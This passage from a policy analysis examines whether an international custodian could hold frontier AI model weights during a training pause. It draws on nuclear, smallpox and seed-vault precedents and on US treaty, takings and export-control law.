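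People may notice what equipment misses. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews highly feasible within a year. They would protect informants with asylum and with reporting channels that withstand state surveillance, and hold interviews in neutral places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is less certain that such programmes work, because the result depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The number makes a great difference. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, then among *n* people

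chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% with fifty people and 14% with three. A secret training run needs a sizeable team, while keeping a secret copy needs only an administrator and someone to give the order, and a government would pick both for their loyalty. Whistleblowers are therefore a much better safeguard against hidden training than against hidden copies.

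Inspectors can verify deletion on hardware they already know about. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector sends a drive enough random data to fill it, then asks for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a drive that returns every bit has no room left for the old file. This works only if the inspector knows the drive's true capacity. Shredding the drive in front of witnesses is cruder but easier to trust. Both methods could clear the servers of a data centre that once ran the model, but they would not reveal a backup in an undeclared building.

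Running a hidden copy is riskier than storing it. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring above the computing power of sixteen H100 chips. A single server that can run Kimi K3 slightly exceeds that threshold in raw speed, but it is easy to conceal. Three hundred such servers would contain 2,400 advanced chips, and inspectors who track chips from the factory would have a fair chance of noticing that so many were missing. With good chip controls, a custodian could therefore become fairly confident that nobody was running another copy on a large scale, but it could never be confident that no other copy existed.

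Looking for signs that a hidden copy is in use is a weaker check than it seems, because some of the most dangerous uses may go unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart expect outsiders to notice a powerful model at work across an economy, but warn that AI development and cyber operations may be difficult to detect. A government planning a breakout would want its hidden copy for these two purposes.

Custody would also make violations easier to prove, even if inspectors could not find every copy. Where companies may keep their weights, an inspector who finds a file still has to show that someone misused it. If the treaty requires the depositor to hand over or delete every copy, keeping one is itself a violation, and a single informant with a drive could prove it. The same rule might also tempt states to cheat early. A government that suspects its rival of keeping a copy has a reason to keep one too,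 and the custodian could not reassure either of them.

### What a perfect deposit would still miss

Even if every depositor is honest and the custodian holds the only copy, the people who trained the model still know how they did it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between thousands and tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Barnett and Scher treat protecting algorithmic secrets as a separate problem from protecting weights.

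Retraining also gets easier with time. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. In the earlier example, the party with 10,000 chips needed eight years to replace the model. After three years of progress at this rate, it would need about 107 days. Some advances come in one jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as training. A deposit would lose its value much faster under a treaty that restricted only training.

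The custodian also cannot control model outputs saved before the pause. Anyone who has them can still use them to train another model by distillation, even after the weights are in custody.

Open-weight models set a more immediate limit, because custody can withhold only the capabilities that a deposited model has beyond the best model anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that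 leading labs have not released. A custodian that received those too would withhold more than three months of progress.

Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop that is well above the average rate. These are costs of running models, so they should not be combined with the threefold fall in training. They suggest that a state without the deposited model could soon get similar work from an open one on a modest number of chips, which inspectors would also find harder to notice.

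### Would a pause freeze the open-weight lag or close it?

The answer depends on what the pause limits and whom it binds. A limit on training computation that applied to everyone would come close to freezing the lag. Developers of open models could not lawfully carry out the large runs needed to catch up. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, matching a model that took 10<sup>27</sup> would require methods a thousand times more efficient. At a threefold improvement each year, that takes

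log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

As a rough guide, a deposit might stay valuable for several years under a strict global pause. Effective restrictions on research would lengthen that period, and AI that speeds up research would shorten it. Developers could still narrow the gap with the deposited models somewhat by fine-tuning existing open models.

The gap that custody protected would be three months, or somewhat more with the unreleased models, but three months is a long time at the current pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. The new rate is about seven times the old one, so three months of progress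 now equals about 21 months at the earlier rate. This is one company's data on one kind of text, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, a shorter lag now may cover as much ability as a longer lag did two years ago.

A ceiling on capability, of the kind Altman and Brockman propose, would tend to close the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, because developers at the ceiling would have to stop while those below it could keep training until they reached it. If open-weight developers kept up their present pace, they would release a model equal to a deposited model at the ceiling within months. The first labs to stop would then have given up their lead, and custody would no longer restrict access to that level of capability.

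A pause that bound only some countries would have much the same effect. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that an agreement between only those two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. Raschka's three-month figure suggests that the six-month estimate is now too long. Even if the nine founders in Forethought's plan divided their weights with perfect security, China could release a comparable model by the following spring.

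Because deposits would lose value at such different rates, a treaty should probably let the custodian stop guarding a model once an open one matches it. The custodian would have to test its deposits against new open models to know when that had happened, so it would need permission to run the deposits occasionally.

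## Have states handed dangerous material to an international custodian before?

No nuclear power has deposited the material for its own bombs with an international custodian. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Later plans required much less. Two arrangements work today, one for a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan and one for the last known stocks of smallpox virus. In both, the country where the material is kept provides the guards.

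| Case | What states would give up | Who would guard it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mines, plants, stockpiles and eventually bombs | An international authority | Rejected |
| Eisenhower's bank, 1953 | A small part of military stockpiles | A new agency | The agency exists, but the bank was never built |
| Article XII.A.5, 1956 | Surplus material from civil reactors | The agency | Never used |
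| Plutonium storage talks, 1978–82 | Surplus civil plutonium | Never settled | No agreement |
| Fuel bank in Kazakhstan | Money to buy uranium | Kazakhstan | In operation |
| Smallpox stocks | All known samples, except those of two countries | The United States and Russia | In operation |

### The offer to give up the bomb

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on how to control them, and David Lilienthal, head of a large public power company, led its technical advisers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries, and build and operate the plants that make bomb material. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such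 as running research reactors, with material leased from the authority.

The advisers chose ownership because they thought inspection alone would fail. If countries may mine uranium for power stations, an inspector has to work out what each mine's output is for, but if only the authority may mine, any other mine is a violation whatever its purpose. They also thought that the effort from mine to bomb would be too large to hide, which isn't true of a model's weights, since a copy fits on a drive.

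The plan relied less on strong guards than on spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles across countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Other states would be warned by a seizure and could respond by taking over the plants in their own territory. This works because a state needs time to produce a bomb using a seized plant. It would work less well for weights, because a state that seized a complete, readable copy could start running the model the same day.

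The advisers' chapter on the transition, also reproduced by Atomic Archive, listed what the United States would eventually have to stop or hand over: its bombs, its stockpiles, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. Negotiators would decide the order. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have facilities on its territory and a lead in atomic weapons. The advisers accepted that the American monopoly could not last, and reported a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

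Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. The text, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the authority and adds punishment for violations. Seizing one of the authority's plants would be an international offence, and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A country that hosted one of the authority's plants could therefore make a bomb sooner by seizing it. A custodian that kept weights next to the chips needed to run them would similarly tempt its host state to seize both.

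The two sides disagreed about when to destroy the bombs. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed at once and new ones banned, without inspection, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's introduction to Baruch's *The Baruch Plan for Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

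I would expect the same quarrel over weights, with the parties' roles depending on who is ahead.

 The country with the strongest models would want verification working before it deposited anything, and its rivals would want the deposit first.

### A bank that began small

President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the UN General Assembly on December 8, proposed that the governments principally involved contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency. Fissionable material means the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The agency would store and protect it in a "bank of fissionable material" that scientists could make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". Its more important task would be to give the material out for medicine, farming and electricity.

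Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, which he saw as an advantage because governments could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. He still hoped the bank would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. In a statement to the conference that adopted the new agency's statute, Eisenhower (1956) repeated that the contributions were to come from material stockpiled for war. But a country that gives up a little of a growing stockpile can still fight a nuclear war, so the bank would have tested the method of custody without restraining any country much.

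The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna. Its statute of October 1956 gives it most of the powers a custodian would need. It must protect material in its possession against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and must not let large amounts build up in any one country or region. Its staff may include guards and may not take instructions from any government. Members, however, decide how much material to contribute, and can make it available to the agency while storing it at home. In practice the IAEA became known for inspecting material that stayed with its owners.

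The statute also lets the agency compel deposits. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a chemical process called reprocessing can separate for use in new fuel or in bombs. Under Article XII.A.5, the agency can require a country to deposit any separated material beyond what it needs for research or for reactors already built or under construction. The power applies only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties ask for its safeguards, so it doesn't reach a nuclear power's military stockpile. The agency must also return the material promptly when the depositor requests it for a permitted use. A pause agreement that copied this clause would let a company recall its weights by naming an acceptable purpose, and the custodian would then rely on inspectors to ensure the company kept to it.

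### The plutonium talks

Twenty years later the agency's staff considered using the power for the first time. The IAEA's 1977 article *International Plutonium Management* explains their concern that inspectors could account for every kilogram of plutonium in a country, but no rule stopped the country from accumulating more. A country with a large enough stock could quickly acquire a nuclear explosive. A pause that limits only AI training has the same gap, because it places no limit on holding model weights.

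The staff thought a plutonium store was affordable, though they doubted that the IAEA would pay for one itself. They thought many countries would be very eager for someone to take their used fuel permanently, but would want compensation for the plutonium inside it and might want that plutonium back. If AI companies behaved the same way, a custodian could easily collect retired models but would have great difficulty collecting current ones.

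In December 1978 the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened an expert group to design an international plutonium store. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (De Montmollin, 1983) describes how the group spent three years on the details of one scheme. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. The experts sent all three to the IAEA's board without recommending any of them, and no store was created. Writing from inside the American arms control agency, Turrentine was already asking in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) how to keep the idea alive.

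Even the countries that took part did not plan to move much plutonium. John Moore, a British energy minister, told Parliament that Britain expected to store only plutonium from reprocessing in Britain. He described the proposals as an extension of existing IAEA safeguards. On that view, custody would have added international controls to plutonium that stayed where it was, and the British government could still have overridden them.

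The talks concerned civil plutonium and took place in peacetime, among states that already belonged to a working agency with the legal power to hold the material. They still failed because the states could not agree on how restrictive the rules should be. Negotiators of a treaty on model weights would have none of those advantages, although a frightening AI incident might give them more urgency than the plutonium experts had.

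### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA did eventually open a bank for a much less sensitive material, low-enriched uranium. This fuels ordinary power stations but cannot be used in a bomb without much more enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is up to 4.95% in the bank's uranium, compared with roughly 90% in weapons. The bank exists to reassure countries that they can get fuel in a crisis, so they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make bomb material.

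The IAEA's fuel bank began when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise $100 million elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). By May 2009, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had together pledged more than $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank on December 3, 2010, and shipments in October and December 2019 completed its stock of 90 tonnes, according to the IAEA. That is enough to fill the core of one large reactor, or to refuel it three times.

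Accounts differ on how long the fuel bank's money will last. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that $150 million covers the first ten years of operation, while The Astana Times' *IAEA purchases low-enriched uranium for LEU Bank in Kazakhstan* says twenty years. Because donors paid in advance, the bank does not have to ask member states for money every year. The IAEA used the donations to buy uranium, so no government had to surrender anything it might later want back. Russia and the United States also keep their own fuel reserves, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* notes.

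The uranium sits in steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The terms are in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the law that approved the host agreement. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it. A Kazakh company operates the store, and Kazakh police and guards protect it. The IAEA may fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, and its staff have the right to enter at any time, though Kazakhstan may escort them. Kazakh officials may enter without the IAEA's consent for safety inspections or emergencies, but the operator must record and report each visit.

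Kazakhstan pays nearly all the storage costs and charges the IAEA one euro a year. The agreement took effect on January 31, 2017 for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the bank had to leave the country, Kazakhstan would pay for the move.

These terms would reveal a seizure quickly but could not prevent one. That is adequate for reactor fuel, since a government that took the cylinders would still need an enrichment plant and time to make a bomb. The same terms would be too weak for model weights. The emergency clause alone would be dangerous, because an official who spent an hour alone with an unencrypted file could leave with a copy before the operator's report arrived.

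The release rules are a better model. A country can ask for fuel only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy more on the market, from another state or from anyone else. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, a recent finding that it has not diverted declared material, and no inspection dispute before the agency's board. The director general decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the board informed. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and it cannot enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's agreement.

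Because the board settled the criteria in advance, it does not have to negotiate each release during a crisis, when members would be most tempted to favour friendly states. A weights treaty could also set criteria in advance for some decisions, such as releasing a model to test a defence against a cyberattack, but criteria for ending a pause would be much harder to write.

Kazakhstan may yet receive more sensitive material. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear* reports that the country has been mentioned as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium in a deal between Tehran and Washington. Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under an earlier nuclear deal, to escape sanctions. Other governments have much less leverage of that kind over the United States or China, which have the strongest AI models.

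### The smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign that ended the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. Laboratory samples had become the main remaining danger, and WHO pressed their owners to destroy them or send them to an approved centre. By the mid-1980s, the only known stocks were at the US Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory complex in Siberia, in 1994.

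WHO had no high-security laboratory of its own, and both centres already worked with it on smallpox. The choice also left one collection on each side of the Cold War, so neither superpower had to trust the other with the only samples. This let the two leading military powers keep their samples when most of the world gave up all those it had declared. WHO inspects both laboratories for safety every two years, and its advisers review proposals for research on the live virus, but American and Russian guards protect the buildings.

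The arrangement was supposed to be temporary. WHO experts first recommended destroying the smallpox stocks in 1986. WHO set a deadline of the end of 1993, and later another of June 30, 1999. Shortly before the second deadline, the United States decided to keep its virus. WHO's member states postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they allowed the United States and Russia to keep their stocks for research without setting a new deadline. They discussed the issue again in 2007, 2011 and 2014 but still set no deadline.

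Supporters of keeping the virus argued that scientists needed it to develop and test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. They also feared that someone had a hidden stock. Opponents replied that every year of storage risked another escape, and that scientists could do much of the work with the virus's published genetic sequence or with related viruses. WHO could recommend destruction but could not force either country to carry it out. A custodian of model weights might also see their destruction postponed repeatedly, each time for a plausible reason, and the states with physical possession would have the most influence over the decision.

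The fear of hidden stocks was reasonable. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later described how the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of smallpox for weapons while Moscow was one of WHO's two official centres. Stocks can also go undeclared through carelessness. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at a government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some still containing live virus.

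Smallpox resembles weights more closely than uranium does. A laboratory can grow more virus from a tiny sample without visibly depleting the original stock, so WHO, like a custodian of weights, could never prove that it knew of every copy. Scientists may also be able to rebuild the virus without a sample. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The official stocks are still worth guarding, because most people who might misuse smallpox could not make it themselves. Custody of weights would similarly help against weak actors for as long as retraining stayed expensive.

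### How weights differ

Belfield borrows from nuclear institutions because frontier training, like nuclear energy, depends on large, expensive and visible equipment. In 2024 he counted only five to ten companies that international rules would need to cover. Many steps in the chip supply chain had one to three suppliers, while each type of equipment under nuclear export controls had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a good argument for applying nuclear methods to chips, but a much weaker one for custody of weights, because copying a finished file requires none of the equipment used for training.

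Weights also lose their value much faster. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 is still there after 24,000 years, so a plutonium store has to outlast the governments that build it. The fuel bank took nine years to go from board approval to a full stock. If the computing needed to match a given model kept falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate it has, then over nine years it would fall by a factor of

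3<sup>9</sup> ≈ 20,000.

If a weights custodian took as long to set up, many companies could cheaply reproduce its models by the time it opened. It would have to be ready within months, probably in an existing building with borrowed staff. Because weights become outdated quickly, the custodian could also be temporary, and states might accept one for five years when they would refuse a permanent one.

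Ownership is the other large difference. In 1946 the American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so Baruch could offer them on its behalf. Private companies own most of today's frontier models, and their investors paid for them. Euratom, the European nuclear community, formally owns the fissile material that European power companies use, but no comparable body has a claim on weights. The American order of June 2026 that suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models shows how quickly a government can restrict what a company does with its model. But a government that promised those models to an international custodian would first have to obtain them by purchase, agreement or law.

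## What legal authority would a custodian need?

A custodian would need a treaty that creates it and defines what states must deposit, property rules that let it hold files it might not own, an agreement by its host state not to interfere, and national laws that make companies hand over the weights. States have set up international bodies and protected their buildings many times, so the treaty and the host agreement would need careful drafting but little new law. The property rules have two near precedents, but neither quite fits. The biggest gap is the power to compel companies, at least in the United States. In June 2026 the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models in an evening, but it relied on export law, which can stop a company from sharing weights but cannot make it deliver them.

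### Creating the custodian and defining the deposit

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for example to own property, sign contracts and bring claims. International organisations get it from the treaty that founds them. After gunmen in Jerusalem murdered Folke Bernadotte, a United Nations mediator, the International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the UN could claim compensation in its own right, even from a state that was not yet a member. A custodian would want the same standing if agents of a government outside its treaty stole weights. It could not require that government to deposit weights, though, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

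Defining the deposit is harder, and drafters have less to copy. The United States briefly had a definition in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the rule as covering closed models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, and also deleted the export classification for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

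The current American definition is based on a model's abilities rather than the computing used to train it. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their abilities in cyber operations. A treaty could not use this definition, because the other parties could not check it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone can apply that threshold, but it would cover many models that no longer matter.

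The drafters would also have to specify which files the treaty covers, since a company may hold the base model, dozens of checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed copies. The simplest solution is probably for the parties to agree at signature on a list of named models and their hashes, with a general clause covering any model whose training started from one on the list. That clause would not cover distilled models, so the treaty would have to name them separately.

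### Who would own a deposited model?

Euratom has separated ownership from possession since the 1950s. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil industry. Article 87 gives states and companies an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of whatever they have properly acquired, so a power company can use fuel in its reactor that belongs to the Community.

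The Community has little commercial stake in the materials it owns. Its supply agency keeps an account of their value, and under Article 89 the holder bears any loss and keeps any gain. Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the system if circumstances change, and Article 91 leaves all other property to national law. Ownership gives the Community a legal basis for control, because the holder's right of use depends on accepting inspections, safety rules and the agency's option to buy.

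Euratom owns only nuclear material under its safeguards, which exclude material that a state is processing or storing for its armed forces. France could therefore join without giving Euratom ownership of its bombs. A weights treaty with the same exception would let every defence ministry keep a copy, and rivals would worry more about defence ministries than about any other holder.

Genebanks store duplicates of their seeds in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in Norway's far north. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the arrangement to a safety deposit box. The depositor still owns the seeds, and nobody else may withdraw them or open the box. The legal basis is a contract that each genebank signs, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021). NordGen, the Nordic genebank, handles deposits free of charge. According to FAO, the UN's food agency, the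 governing body of an international treaty on plant genetic resources endorsed the vault in 2007 and receives a report from Norway every two years.

The contract worked in 2015, when a research centre that could no longer use its genebank in Aleppo because of the Syrian war withdrew its seeds and started new collections elsewhere. But a right to withdraw model weights on demand would defeat the purpose of a pause. The vault also requires depositors to keep a working collection of their own, which suits a backup, but a custodian of weights would have to forbid depositors from keeping working copies.

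During a pause, a custodian would need the legal right to keep a company's model weights until agreed conditions are met, even if the company asks for them back. Commercial law has allowed this kind of arrangement, called a pledge, for centuries. A pawnbroker holds a watch without owning it, and the customer cannot have it back before repaying the loan. A treaty could adopt the same rule with different conditions, but no international body currently holds private companies' property on those terms.

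It is also unclear what property rights exist in model weights. Copyright is doubtful, since US law requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights. Companies mainly rely on contracts and on trade secret law, which protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Depositing weights under a duty of confidence should preserve that protection. A leak might end it, so depositors would want the custodian to accept liability for leaks.

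Leaving ownership of the weights with the companies looks better than transferring it to the custodian. An owner inherits lawsuits, including claims from writers who say a developer trained on their books without permission, and American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. A custodian that held the weights without owning them could leave those disputes to the company. It would still need a rule that no court order about copyright could force it to release or destroy the weights early.

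### What would the host state have to promise?

Under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, a state may not search, requisition or confiscate UN property, and no court may hear a case against the UN unless it waives its immunity. The UN's archives are inviolable, including documents it holds but does not own. A custodian needs the same protection for material it holds, because the weights would belong to somebody else. The convention also exempts articles for official use from import and export restrictions. A custodian would want that exemption to name weights and chips, because otherwise the host country could stop deposited weights from leaving by refusing an export licence.

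Under the 1947 agreement on the UN's New York headquarters, American officials may not enter the site on official duty without the Secretary-General's consent. The United States must protect the site from outside disturbance and, if public services fail, treat its needs as equal to those of essential federal agencies. The public services clause would matter more for a data centre that runs models than for an office building, because the host could shut the models down by cutting off the electricity, without entering the site.

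There is also a precedent for protecting deposits. The Bank for International Settlements, in Basel, Switzerland, serves central banks. Its 1930 charter makes its assets and all deposits entrusted to it immune from expropriation and seizure, in peace and in war. A treaty on weights could use nearly the same wording.

In 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state registers in a Luxembourg data centre, so that its government could continue to work if an attack or occupation cut it off from its servers at home. The two countries wrote a special agreement for this "data embassy" because a room of servers doesn't clearly count as an embassy under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the data are immune from search and seizure.

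Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg shows that a host country can grant inviolability to servers, which is most of what a custodian needs from its host. Estonia owns the data and trusts itself with them, so it needs protection only from Luxembourg and from thieves. A custodian also needs protection from the depositor's own government, which might want the weights back. The custodian's agreement with the host would have to stop the host from helping that government, for instance by carrying out its court orders.

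Immunity from lawsuits would need particular care if the custodian sold access to models. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that organisations relying on a general American statute of 1945 have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over commercial activity. A custodian in the United States that charged users for queries could therefore be sued, unless its own treaty granted more immunity. In Europe, human rights law favours limits on immunity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted an organisation's immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) partly because the people suing had another reasonable way to pursue their claim. The custodian would therefore do well to offer depositors arbitration from the start.

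All of these promises depend on a host that keeps them, but in law they are the easiest part of the scheme.

### Could the United States make companies hand weights over?

A treaty alone probably would not give a custodian enough legal authority in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the country internationally without becoming law that American courts enforce, so Congress would have to pass a statute. Congress has passed similar laws before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and provided compensation for existing owners. Private companies could not own the material again until 1964. A 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention admits international inspectors to private plants and lets a company sue the United States if an inspector's actions amount to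 taking its property.

Compensation would be the largest cost. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. In that case, Monsanto had given a federal agency data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law had guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted it, but not if Monsanto knew then that the agency might disclose it. By that reasoning, requiring developers to deposit future models would cost the government less than collecting models already trained, but a pause mainly concerns the latter.

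The company would still be owed compensation even if it kept legal title to the weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a way to support raisin prices. The growers kept a right to some of the money if the government sold the raisins at a profit. The Supreme Court still found a taking because the government had taken the raisins themselves.

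Courts normally award market value, or something like rent if the taking is temporary. For AI models the two could be nearly the same. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion from a model in its first year, and a fifth as much in each year as in the year before. Ignoring interest, the model's total value is

10 + 2 + 0.4 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $12.5 billion,

and a deposit of only two years would cost the company $12 billion of it.

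A pause would raise this sum by stopping competitors from overtaking the model. If earnings then fell by only a tenth each year, the same formula would give 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $100 billion. American courts generally ignore changes in value that the government's own project causes, which favours the lower figure, but the company would argue that the pause and the deposit were separate projects. If the custodian hosted the model for users, it could pass the fees it collected to the owner, which would reduce the compensation owed.

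A ban on running a model would be easier for the government to defend in court than a handover, since courts weigh several factors before they treat a regulation as a taking. Deletion also has some precedent. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That case was about deceiving customers. Congress would have to authorise the same remedy against a developer that had done nothing wrong.

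The First Amendment might also limit the law. Around 2000, two federal appeals courts treated the source code of encryption programs as speech, though one of them later withdrew its opinion. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody reads weights that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the Supreme Court's rules for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. A company that has always kept its weights secret would have trouble arguing that it meant to say something with them. Developers of open-weight models would have a better case, because a custody law would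 stop them from publishing.

The Defense Production Act is the power people tend to propose first. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders ahead of others. President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in an October 2023 order that made developers report who held the weights of their largest models and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could revive the reporting duty, which would help a custodian find out what weights existed.

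Compelling delivery under the Act would be much harder. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act's remaining powers would support an order to supply a model to the government for defence, but they would be an odd basis for sending the model to an international body to restrain American AI. A president who went ahead without clear authority would also face the precedent of 1952, when the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War.

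### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

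The government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The US Commerce Department often sends exporters private letters telling them that a particular sale needs a licence. These letters usually concern a specific customer, such as a Chinese buyer of chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act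 of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation meant to keep items away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for a rule that covered every foreigner.

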